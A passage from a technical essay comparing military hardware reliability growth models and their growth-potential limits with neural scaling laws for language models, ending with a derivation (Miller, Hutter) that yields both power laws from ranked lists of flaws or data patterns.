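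Let *M*_I be the initial MTBF, so that the initial failure intensity is 1/*M*_I. Let *MS*, which the Department of Defense handbook calls the management strategy, be the share of that intensity that comes from modes the engineers will address. Let *d* be the average fix effectiveness. When the engineers have found and fixed every mode they mean to address, two contributions remain:

modes left alone: (1 − *MS*)/*M*_I

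modes fixed imperfectly: *MS*(1 − *d*)/*M*_I

They add up to (1 − *MS* × *d*)/*M*_I. The growth potential is one divided by this sum:

*M*_GP = *M*_I / (1 − *MS* × *d*)

The handbook advises that *MS* usually needs to be at least 0.90 for the newly developed part of a system, and that planning on more than 0.96 isn't prudent for most systems. In Army estimates from 1990, the average fix effectiveness of different systems ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. The next table gives the growth potential as a multiple of the initial MTBF.

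| Average fix effectiveness | 90% of failure rate addressed | 95% addressed | 100% addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

With typical values, the ceiling is about three times the starting MTBF. A tenfold gain would require *MS* × *d* to be 0.9, and a hundredfold gain would require 0.99. To reach 0.99, engineers would need to address more than 99 percent of the original failure rate with fixes that are more than 99 percent effective.

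The same Army estimates include the ratio of initial to mature MTBF. The mean was 0.30, the median was 0.27 and the range was 0.15 to 0.47. So the typical program improved its MTBF by a factor of three or four, and the extremes were about two and seven. (The handbook uses the same symbol for the mature MTBF and for a program's goal, so some of these figures may be targets.)

A mean ratio of 0.30 implies a 3.3-fold gain, slightly more than the typical ceiling of 3.0. The two figures are compatible, because a fix effectiveness of 0.74 instead of 0.70 raises the ceiling to 3.3. A mean gain this close to the ceiling suggests that many programs finished near their growth potential. The two sets of estimates have the same source and may describe the same programs, so neither independently confirms the other.

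Approaching the ceiling takes a long time, and the US Army Evaluation Center recommends a goal of 60 to 80 percent of growth potential. With typical values, this allows an MTBF of only 1.8 to 2.4 times the starting value, so the system would have to enter testing with about half the reliability it needs. Fixes of average effectiveness could not raise the MTBF from 20 hours to 100, as in Nutt's example.

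The ceiling applies to a particular plan and isn't a physical limit. The formula includes only one reduction in each mode's failure rate. If engineers in the typical case could fix every addressed mode a second time, removing 70 percent of its remaining failure rate, the ceiling would rise from 3.0 to 7.4 times the initial MTBF. If they could repeat this indefinitely, it would approach 20 times, limited by the modes they had chosen not to fix. However, they would have to wait longer for each new round of failures.

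The power law has no such limit. With enough test time, it predicts any MTBF a planner might want. The handbook's planning model keeps the MTBF at an average value *M*₁ during a first phase of length *t*₁ and then raises it:

MTBF at time *T* = *M*₁ × (*T*/*t*₁)^α / (1 − α)

Suppose *M*₁ is 50 hours, the program runs 5,000 hours of tests and the growth rate is a modest 0.3. If the first phase lasts 500 hours, the model predicts a final MTBF of 142 hours. If the planner shortens the first phase to 50 hours, the prediction doubles to 284 hours, although nothing about the machine or the fixes has changed. With typical values, the growth potential is 149 hours.

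The handbook warns planners about this and recommends checking every plan against the growth potential. It suggests that the first phase last at least three times *M*_I/*MS*, which gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure that the engineers will fix. But a plan can follow this rule and still be impossible. At the handbook's average growth rate of 0.34, the formula passes three times the initial MTBF when total test time reaches only 7.4 times the length of the first phase.

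### Reliability in operational tests

After development, the US military runs an operational test, in which typical users operate the system in realistic conditions. The results have often been poor. The National Academies review collects several counts of how many systems missed their reliability requirements:

| Systems or tests counted | Period | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tests of the most expensive programs | 1985–1990 | 59% |
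| Operational tests of the most expensive programs | 1996–2000 | 80% |
| The most expensive Army systems | 1997–2006 | about 67% |
| Systems reported to Congress (52) | 2006–2011 | 50% |
| Systems in a separate review (15) | fiscal 2011 | 60% |
| All systems under the Pentagon's test office (170) | since 1985 | 30% |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. It covers a wider group of systems, and it may count a system as a success if it failed one test but passed a later one. Still, a substantial share of systems failed by every count.

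All 52 systems reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011 went into full-rate production, even though half had missed their requirements. Poor reliability cost the military money later. After seven years of production, the Air Force had to budget an extra $400 million to correct quality problems in the F-22A fighter and help it meet its basic reliability requirement. The head of the test office estimated that adding 2.4 hours to the mean time to failure of one Seahawk helicopter model would have saved $592 million over 20 years.

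Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, blamed a lack of engineering expertise. He told the National Academies panel that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms eliminated military standards and deeply cut program staff. A 2008 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that no amount of testing would make up for a badly planned reliability program.

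This is partly because, in the growth potential formula, the MTBF ceiling is proportional to the initial MTBF. A system that enters testing with a fifth of its required reliability will probably still fall short after a thorough test program. The National Academies trace the shortfalls in operational tests to low reliability at the earliest stages of development testing. They consider the usual commercial approach of designing reliability in from the start much more successful than the Pentagon's habit of relying on testing to raise it.

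The panel also describes two patterns typical of struggling programs. In some, the first test produces more failures than the plan allowed for the entire program. In others, estimated reliability stops improving well below its target while engineers keep finding new failure modes. This second pattern is better evidence of plateaus than Jones's re-analysis, because it comes from programs in which engineers were trying to improve reliability. It also suggests a different cause from the one Jones proposes. Reliability stops improving while many faults remain, perhaps because each fix removes too little of the total or because design changes introduce new faults.

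Operational tests are also harder than development tests, so a system can miss its requirement even if its reliability grew. Planners try to allow for this. In one Army planning curve, the requirement is an MTBF of 65 hours, but the goal at the end of development testing is 90. The planners expect the MTBF to drop 10 percent, to 81 hours, when soldiers take over. The 16 hours between that and the requirement are a margin for statistical uncertainty.

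### How far engineers can extend the line

The National Academies panel considered three uses of growth models. The first is to decide, before development begins, how much testing a program needs. The panel found this reasonable, since engineers know so little at that stage that no other method is clearly better. It advised engineers to take the growth rate from similar systems.

The panel accepted the models for tracking reliability during development, as long as engineers check the assumptions. It suspected that in many cases the models only fit a curve to the data, and doubted that they did this better than ordinary regression.

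The panel did not support using growth models to predict when a system will reach its required reliability, or how reliable it will be at a given time, unless someone first comprehensively validates the models. It thought such a validation would probably show repeatedly that they can't predict reliability "past the very near future".

The panel gives good reasons to expect longer forecasts to be less accurate, though it doesn't report a study that compared long forecasts with results. Test time is often a poor predictor of reliability, because improvement depends on what the engineers do with the failures. The models also generally don't account for changes in test conditions. Both problems get worse in longer forecasts, since a program is less likely to keep the same staff, budget and test environment.

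The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* is more favourable. It calls forecasting the main value of any growth model and says that development data from many kinds of equipment fit Duane's line well. However, a good fit to past data doesn't show that the line will continue. The manual restricts the model to development testing and requires steady effort throughout.

Short-term forecasts can rely on information about individual failure modes instead of the curve. For example, the projection for Crow's record, from 7.7 hours to 10.8, uses the engineers' estimates of how effective each of the 16 postponed fixes will be, which range from 0.46 to 0.92. The National Academies warn that such estimates are subjective, but in this case they make little difference. Setting the effectiveness of every fix to 0.55 gives 9.7 hours, and 0.85 gives 11.2.

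Failure modes that haven't appeared yet matter more. The Department of Defense handbook estimates their contribution from how often new modes were still appearing at the end of the test. Without that term, the projected MTBF would be 14.4 hours, a third higher. Sixteen modes are enough for a rough estimate of failures over the next few hundred hours, but a forecast of a hundredfold improvement would depend almost entirely on modes too rare to have appeared in a 400-hour test.

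## What controlled training experiments measured

Researchers measure learning curves by experiment, repeating training runs with more or less data as often as they can afford. A hardware program goes through its growth test only once, so engineers can't rerun it from the original design to find out how much of the result was luck. Each point on a learning curve is usually far more precise than a hardware test's estimate of MTBF, but the slope is less certain. Recent estimates of the data exponent for language models range from about 0.13 to 0.37, and some of the widest disagreements come from different fits to the same runs.

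### How the experiments work

To find the best model for each subset of the data, Hestness and colleagues trained many candidates with different numbers of parameters and usually different settings of the training procedure. The general form of the curve through the best models' errors is a power law plus a constant:

error = *A* × *D*^(−*b*) + *C*

where *C* is the irreducible error.

Large test sets make each point on a learning curve precise. If a model gets 10 percent of 50,000 images wrong, the measured error rate is within about 3 percent of its true value 19 times out of 20. Researchers can also retrain a model from a different random starting point to see how much of a result is luck. Hestness and colleagues did this for some of their translation models and used the median result.

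The weak point is the search for the best model. When the word-prediction models trained on 10 percent of the data fell short of the power law, Hestness and colleagues searched harder for good settings, which usually closed much of the gap. This was reasonable because large models are harder to train, but it biases the results towards straight lines, since researchers have less reason to keep searching when a point already lies on the line. Hardware engineers have a similar freedom when they decide after a test which failures to count.

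A model's size also limits what it can learn. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860. Growth potential in hardware is a similar limit, set by the particular design. If the dataset is fixed instead, a larger model lowers the error only to a level that depends on the amount of data, according to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), and beyond some size the error can rise again. Hestness and colleagues therefore let the models grow with the data, so their learning curves describe a series of larger and larger networks.

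### The 2017 results

The four domains gave very different slopes:

| Task | Measure | Slope | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| German–English translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
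| Image classification | Share of images wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used curves like these to calculate how much data each task would need to reach a target error. Language tasks would need the most data because their slopes were the shallowest.

The image experiments clearly show the first two of the curve's three regions. The networks sorted images into 1,000 kinds of object. With fewer than about 25 training images of each kind, they did no better than guessing and got about 99.9 percent wrong. Above that number, the error fell as a power law up to the largest subset, which had 800 images of each kind.

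In 2017, the third region, where error levels off, had not yet appeared in the real tasks. Later work on images has found something like it. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, describes image models whose error stops falling at very large amounts of computation. It also describes "broken" power laws, in which the slope changes partway along the curve.

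Changing the network moved the curve up or down but left the slope almost unchanged. For word prediction, Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs, a type of network that reads text in order, with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. Both had a slope of 0.066, to within about 1 percent. A different training algorithm lowered the loss of the character models by about 5 percent but changed the slope only from 0.094 to 0.095.

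This finding comes from a few networks and doesn't always hold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that one-layer LSTMs improved more steeply with scale than two-layer LSTMs.

The slopes in the table also describe total error. Hestness and colleagues fitted them without the constant *C*, which makes a large difference. When they kept a translation model at one size and included a constant, the slope was 0.30 or 0.36, depending on the size. When they fitted a curve without a constant to the best model at each data size, the slope was 0.128.

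### Language models since 2022

For the Chinchilla study of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The study fitted the loss with separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the amount of data:

loss = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−*a*) + *B* × *D*^(−*b*)

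Here *E* is the irreducible loss, or floor. Large language models usually train on each piece of text only once, so more data also means more training steps. The exponent *b* then measures their combined effect.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and estimated *b* at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The fitting program in the original study had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of that study's lead authors later confirmed. Cutting the data term tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data at the original value of *b* and about 540 times as much at the corrected value.

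Both exponents are several times larger than the 0.066 that Hestness and colleagues found for word prediction. Subtracting the floor could explain much of the gap. In the corrected formula, a very large model trained on 10 billion tokens has a loss of 2.28, of which 1.82 is the floor. The part above the floor falls with a slope of 0.37, but the total loss falls with a slope of only 0.07.

#### Two slopes from the same runs

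The largest recent experiments train models at many combinations of size and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed two such grids. One was another team's Farseer grid, with 404 runs on up to 512 billion tokens. The other was their own SK-Grid, with 134 runs on up to 316 billion. They compared the Chinchilla formula with a coupled one, in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model:

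loss = *E* + (*A* × *N*^(−*a*) + *B* × *D*^(−*c*))^*k*

For a very large model, the data exponent in this formula is *c* × *k*. The next table compares the fits.

| Runs | Formula | Data exponent | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | Separate terms | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | Separate terms | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Farseer | Separate terms | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.16 | 0.03 |
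| SK-Grid | Separate terms | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| SK-Grid | Coupled | 0.20 | 1.14 |

For each set of runs, the fit with the lower floor has the shallower slope. Over a limited range, a steep fall towards a high floor looks much like a shallow fall towards a low one. The slope in Jones's re-analysis of hardware records similarly depended on how large a constant rate Jones subtracted. Videau and colleagues point out that none of their runs got close enough to the floor to determine where it is.

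Liu and Gore (2026) argue from theory in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent should be one third for all current language models, and they find that the Farseer runs also fit this value. The experiment is therefore compatible with exponents of 0.33, 0.24 and 0.16, depending on the formula and which runs the fit includes.

A better test is to predict runs that were not part of the fit. On three large SK-Grid runs, the Chinchilla formula was wrong by 5.2 percent of the loss on average and the coupled formula by 0.7 percent. This favours the shallower slope. On the largest Farseer runs, the two formulas had similar errors of 2.5 and 2.3 percent.

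Smaller experiments, closer to the 2017 design, also suggest shallow slopes. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same text and tuned each combination of model and dataset separately. They estimated an exponent of 0.125 for a very large model, though their datasets ranged only from 100 million to 400 million tokens. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each dataset size. They used statistics of the text to predict slopes of 0.185 for simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the measured curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range.

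#### How far the curves can predict

Many published experiments can't cleanly separate the effect of data from that of model size, because they use only one or a few ratios of tokens to parameters. Data and model size then rise together, as total output and the rate of output did at Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 published designs could tell the two effects apart. Thirteen failed, most of them mildly, and the Chinchilla design passed.

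Even a varied set of runs can leave a long forecast uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for alternative curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method. At 300 times the largest training run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard method hadn't found the best fit, so a better search would narrow it.

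Short forecasts can be very accurate. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) used a fit to models with 1.2 billion to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent throughout its training. That model's training run used roughly three times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. This matches the pattern in hardware, where the National Academies doubted that growth models could predict reliability beyond the very near future.

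### Loss, error and failure on a whole task

The loss in most of these experiments is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Classification error measures only how often the model's first choice is wrong. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9, its loss on that example drops from 0.51 to 0.11, but its error doesn't change, because the right answer was already its first choice.

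The two measures therefore don't have to fall at the same rate. In the 2017 image experiments, the slope was 0.35 for cross-entropy, 0.31 for top-1 error (the share of images on which the model's first choice was wrong), and 0.49 for top-5 error (the share on which the right answer wasn't among its first five choices). Cutting top-5 error tenfold would take about 110 times as much data, compared with about 1,700 times for top-1 error.

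A similar pattern appears when language models get more parameters instead of more data. For the Pythia family of models, tested on legal text, *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives a slope of 0.074 for a measure based on the model's top prediction, 0.115 for the top ten predictions, and 0.147 for the top hundred.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. The chance of failing the whole task is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, where *p* here is the error rate per step. If *p* falls with a slope of 0.3, each tenfold cut in *p* takes about 2,150 times as much data.

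| Errors per step | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% |

The first tenfold cut in the error rate per step reduces task failures by a factor of only 2.5, and later cuts reduce them by nearly ten. So if the error rate per step follows a power law, the task failure curve starts almost flat and then steepens towards the same slope. The curve will differ if the system can notice and correct its errors.

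Sengupta and colleagues cite a study in which, once a model had solved most problems, the share still unsolved fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. This is slower than the exponential decline expected if every problem had the same chance of success on each attempt. One likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty, so the remaining ones are increasingly those the model rarely solves.

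Performance on real tasks can also change irregularly as the loss improves. Sengupta and colleagues report that when networks are trained on graphs, such as molecules, the training objective often improves steadily with more data while performance on the intended task fluctuates. Xu and colleagues tested a new training method that slightly lowered their largest model's loss, from 3.35 to 3.32. The model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 45 to 55 percent, but its accuracy on a test of physical common sense stayed at about 60 percent. A data exponent for loss therefore cannot replace measuring failures on the task itself.

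### How low the measured errors go

Evidence about high reliability requires curves that continue to very low error rates, and the published curves don't extend far toward them. The next table shows how much each quantity fell over the experiment's range of data, calculated from the fitted slopes.

| Quantity | Range of data | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in word prediction, 2017 | 400-fold | 1.5 times |
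| First-choice error on images, 2017 | 32-fold | 2.9 times |
| First-five error on images, 2017 | 32-fold | 5.4 times |
| Data term of the loss, Chinchilla (corrected) | 100-fold | 5.4 times |
| Data term of the loss, Farseer (separate terms) | 512-fold | 4.5 times |
| Data term of the loss, SK-Grid (separate terms) | 1,000-fold | 8.5 times |

These improvements are all less than tenfold, about as large as the MTBF gains of two to seven times in US Army development programs. To fail less than once in a billion hours, a system that made one safety-critical decision every second would have to get fewer than about three in 10 trillion wrong. Reaching that rate from an error rate of 1 percent would take more than ten successive tenfold improvements.

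Some easier tasks reach lower error rates. On images of handwritten digits, test error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, and the best networks misread fewer than one in a hundred. But the standard test set has only 10,000 images, so a network with a true error rate of one in a million would have about a 1 percent chance of making even one mistake on it.

Wrong labels set another limit on measured error. If 0.5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors 0.5 percent of the time, and the measured curve will level off there even if the model is still improving. A real floor can also be missed if it lies just below the lowest measured error, and even a precise fit within the measured range cannot rule one out. The two fits to the Farseer runs put the floor at 0.45 and 0.03, although the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5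 percent of the variation in held-out runs within the measured range.

### What changes between model generations

A learning curve shows the effect of adding data while everything else stays the same, including the network type, the training method and how researchers choose the data. AI developers change all of these from one generation of models to the next.

When a slope is shallow, a change to training that lowers the loss slightly can replace a lot of data. The training algorithm that lowered the loss of the 2017 character models by 5 percent was worth about 1.7 times as much data. At a slope of 0.3, the same reduction would be worth only 1.2 times as much. Xu and colleagues estimate that their method, which adds training on text with some words hidden, is worth about 1.3 times as much data.

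Choosing the data carefully might also change the slope. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, describes experiments on image classifiers in which error fell faster than a power law because researchers discarded the less useful training examples. In theory, error can fall nearly exponentially, but only with a good way to tell which examples are useful.

Prices reflect the combined effect of such changes, cheaper computing and competition between companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold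 on a second. These figures describe the price of constant performance over time, so they can't be converted into a data exponent.

Scores on hard benchmarks have also risen much faster than any of these learning curves would suggest. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, the technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The share of unsolved problems had fallen about 40-fold in 14 months. On a learning curve with a slope of 0.3, that reduction would take more than 200,000 times as much data. Developers can't have added nearly that much data in that time, so most of the gain must have come from other changes.

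The closest parallel in hardware is replacing a design instead of continuing to test the old one. Duane's slope describes how one design improves under test and doesn't limit how reliable its successor can be. A new design can start at a higher MTBF, and its growth potential rises in proportion. A jet engine program with a growth rate of 0.3 would need about 2,150 times its original test time to cut its failure rate tenfold, but a better engine might start at that lower rate.

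A replacement also brings new failure modes, which the old test record can't reveal. Something similar happens with neural networks. Xu and colleagues compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one trained with the improved method, on 10 million tokens of new text. The improved model assigned the right token at least 2.7 times as much probability in 6.6 percent of cases, and less probability by at least the same factor in 5.4 percent. Two models trained with the same method would also differ to some extent. Still, a long record of use with one model is only a rough guide to where its successor will fail.

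## One derivation that yields both power laws

The generator with three faults improved quickly and then almost stopped because little was left to fix. A power law needs a much longer list of faults, so that rare ones still turn up after the common ones have been fixed. In *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, written for NASA, Miller (1985) worked out what kind of list produces Crow's model. Recent theories of neural learning curves use the same sum, with patterns in the training data in place of faults.

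### From a list of flaws to Crow's model

Miller starts with a system that contains many design flaws. Flaw number *i* causes failures at random at its own constant rate, λᵢ, independently of the others. Engineers remove it completely the first time it causes a failure, so the chance that it is still there after *t* hours is e^(−λᵢ*t*). Adding up all the flaws gives

expected failures by time *t* = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*))

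failure intensity at time *t* = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ*t*)

Now rank the flaws from the most to the least frequent and suppose that their rates follow a power law:

λᵢ = γ × *i*^(−η)

Here γ is the rate of the most frequent flaw, and η, the rate exponent, measures how fast the rates fall with rank. If the list is infinite, η must be above 1, because otherwise the rates add up to infinity.

After *t* hours, the engineers have probably found the flaws with rates well above 1/*t* and missed those with rates well below it. The flaw with a rate of 1/*t* has rank (γ*t*)^(1/η), so by this rough argument they should have found about that many flaws.

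To get the exact constant, replace the sum with an integral over rank, *x*, and substitute *u* = γ*t* × *x*^(−η):

∫ (1 − e^(−γ*t* *x*^(−η))) d*x* = (γ*t*)^(1/η) × (1/η) ∫ (1 − e^(−*u*)) *u*^(−1/η − 1) d*u*

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. Integration by parts reduces the right-hand one, including the factor 1/η, to Γ(1 − 1/η), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Therefore

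expected failures = Γ(1 − 1/η) × (γ*t*)^(1/η)

This is Crow's formula with β = 1/η, so the growth rate α is 1 − 1/η. Differentiating gives the intensity:

failure intensity = (1/η) × Γ(1 − 1/η) × γ^(1/η) × *t*^(−(1 − 1/η))

Suppose η is 2 and γ is 1 per hour, so that the flaws have rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Then Γ(1/2) is 1.772, and the formula predicts about 18 failures by hour 100 and 177 by hour 10,000. The intensity falls tenfold over that period, from 0.089 to 0.0089 failures per hour. Summing over the individual flaws instead of integrating gives 17.2 and 176.7 failures. Miller proved that the sum and the integral always differ by less than one flaw.

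The next table shows where the remaining failures come from at hour 100.

| Rank of flaw | Failures per 1,000 hours while present | Chance it is still present | Expected contribution per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 78% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 96% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.1 |

Most of the failure intensity at time *t* comes from flaws with rates fairly close to 1/*t*. More frequent flaws have probably been removed already, and much rarer ones seldom cause a failure. As the test continues, the flaws that contribute most are increasingly rare. Each rarer group takes longer to find but contains more flaws, so improvement is slow but doesn't stop.

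A fixed list of rates reproduces the average curve of Crow's model but gives less random variation. The standard deviation of the number of failures in the first 100 hours is 2.7 with fixed rates and 4.2 in Crow's model. Miller gets Crow's model exactly by letting the rates scatter at random around the power law. The random rates also explain why the failure intensity in Crow's model falls as much over a stretch without failures as over one with them. Without failures, engineers have nothing to fix, but the lack of failures is also evidence that the system had fewer flaws to begin with, and the two effects cancel exactly.

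A fixed list also avoids the infinite intensity that Crow's formula gives at time zero. In the example, the intensity starts at 1.64 failures per hour, the sum of all the rates, and converges to the power law within a few hours.

The assumption that flaws act independently is only approximate. Miller reports that G. E. Migneault, a NASA researcher, had seen a program with two bugs fail more often than the two versions with just one of the bugs fixed did combined.

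### From a list of patterns to a learning curve

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner much simpler than a neural network. Each example contains one pattern, such as a particular word, from an unlimited list, and the pattern determines the right answer. The learner memorises its training set, so it always answers correctly if the pattern appeared there. Any other pattern counts as an error.

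Suppose a pattern makes up a fraction *p* of all examples. The chance that it is missing from a training set of *D* examples is (1 − *p*)^*D*, and the chance that the next example contains it is *p*. Multiplying these and adding up all the patterns gives

expected error after *D* examples = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*D*

For a rare pattern, (1 − *p*)^*D* is very close to e^(−*pD*), so each term is approximately *p*e^(−*pD*). This has the same form as λe^(−λ*t*), one flaw's contribution to the failure intensity, with *p* in place of λ and *D* in place of *t*.

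| Hardware under test | Learner |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Pattern |
| Rate λ | Frequency *p* |
| Test time *t* | Number of training examples *D* |
| Engineers remove the flaw at its first failure | The learner memorises the pattern at its first appearance |
| Chance the flaw is still present, e^(−λ*t*) | Chance the pattern is still unseen, (1 − *p*)^*D* |
| Failure intensity, Σ λe^(−λ*t*) | Expected error, Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*D* |

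The match is exact for systems used in separate trials, such as missile firings. In an appendix, Miller considers flaws that each have a fixed probability *p* of causing a failure in any one trial. After *D* trials, the expected number of failures in the next trial is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*D*, the same sum that Hutter derived for a learner 36 years later.

If the frequencies fall as rank to the power −η, the error must therefore fall as a power of *D* with the exponent

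*b* = 1 − 1/η = (η − 1)/η

The constants agree too. For η = 2, Hutter gives an error of 0.886/√*D*, and the example machine's intensity is 0.886/√*t*.

Hutter also calculates a running average, the total number of errors so far divided by the number of examples. This corresponds to Duane's cumulative failure rate, and it is 1/(1 − *b*) times the current error, the same ratio as between Duane's two rates. Both averages can mislead. If a limited number of patterns are all equally common, the current error falls exponentially, but the running average falls only as 1/*D*, like a Duane plot after a burst of early failures.

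#### Learning that takes more than one example

A real network may need to see a pattern several times to learn it. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum and describes learning as a frontier that moves down the ranked list. Patterns above the frontier are mostly learned, and those below it are mostly unlearned. The frontier's rank grows as *D*^(1/η), just as the number of flaws found does in the hardware model. The reducible loss is roughly the total frequency of the patterns below the frontier.

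Zou and colleagues prove that the exponent stays the same if the learner has to see each pattern *m* times to learn it. It also stays the same if engineers can't find the cause of a failure until it has happened several times. In the example with η = 2, needing three failures to diagnose each flaw makes the failure intensity 1.9 times as high late in the test, but the slope is still 0.5.

Imperfect fixes do more damage because they bring back the growth potential limit. If each flaw in the example gets a single fix that cuts its failure rate by 70 percent, the intensity at hour 100 is 0.56 failures per hour instead of 0.089, and further testing hardly lowers it. If the engineers fix each flaw again every time it recurs, the slope of 0.5 returns, though the intensity is higher than with perfect fixes.

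### What the numerical checks tested

Hutter ran two checks and trained no neural network. The first used artificial data with frequencies that followed an exact power law, and the fitted slopes were close to the theoretical values of 0.5 for η = 2 and 0.091 for η = 1.1. The second used the first 20,469 words of a book. The memorising learner's error fell roughly as a power law at first and then faster, because the text contained a limited number of different words.

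Zou and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a task designed to fit the theory. The network learned to reproduce whichever of 1,000 artificial tokens it received as input. Nothing it learned about one token was supposed to help with another. The training sets had between 1,000 and 100,000 samples.

| η | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
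| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The agreement is close, but it can't confirm that the network learned each token from a single example. There are only 1,000 tokens, so large training sets contain nearly all of them. For η = 1.5, tokens missing from the training set make up about 7 percent of all inputs at 1,000 samples and only 0.14 percent at 100,000. Over that range, a learner that needed one example of each token would have cut its error about 50-fold, but a slope of 0.34 corresponds to only about a fivefold cut. Most of the error that remained at 100,000 samples must have come from tokens that the network had seen but not yet learned. The version of the theory in which a token must be seen many times could explain this.

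Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) ran a harder test, with a mixed result, in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. They generated strings from an artificial grammar whose rules expand each symbol into several others over a number of levels. At one level, the frequencies of the rules followed a power law. Deep networks trained to classify the strings improved with the predicted slope, (η − 1)/η, but only once they had enough data to learn the rest of the grammar.

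When the task was to predict the last symbol of a string, the slope depended on the grammar's hierarchical structure and no longer on the frequencies. This is a serious problem for applying the derivation to language models, because their data exponents come from predicting the next token. Cagnetta and colleagues also object that a theory of memorisation doesn't explain how a network gets better at examples unlike those it has seen.

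### Converting slopes into rate exponents

Rearranging the formula for the slope gives

η = 1/(1 − slope)

The next table applies it to slopes from hardware programs and language-model experiments.

| Measurement | Slope | η |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tested by time or distance, mean | 0.34 | 1.52 |
| Hardware tested by time or distance, range | 0.23–0.53 | 1.30–2.13 |
| Chinchilla runs, original and corrected fits | 0.28–0.37 | 1.39–1.59 |
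| Farseer runs, coupled and separate fits | 0.16–0.24 | 1.19–1.32 |

The hardware mean falls inside the Chinchilla range, but converting the slopes to η adds no evidence of a shared cause. Any slope between 0 and 1 corresponds to some η above 1, whatever caused it, and similar slopes give similar values of η. The overlap also depends on which experiment represents language models, since most of the Farseer range lies below the hardware range.

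The hardware values depend on which failures engineers count. Braun and Paine (1977), in *A Comparative Study of Models for Reliability Growth*, analysed 52 failures of a complex electronic system during development. Fitting Crow's model to all of them gives a β of 0.837, which converts to an η of 1.19. Many of these failures repeated an earlier mode, which can't happen in Miller's model. When Braun and Paine kept only the first failure from each mode, plus the failures that belonged to no recurring mode, β fell to 0.620 and η rose to 1.61. The same test record can therefore give values at either end of the language-model range in the table.

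A real test of the theory would measure the list itself and compare the predicted slope with the observed one. Some software data come close to allowing this. E. N. Adams of IBM estimated how often individual bugs caused failures in the company's products. According to Miller, that work found that the number of bugs with a given failure rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), read the published tables as showing an exponent of −1.5 among the more frequent bugs and −1 among the rarer ones.

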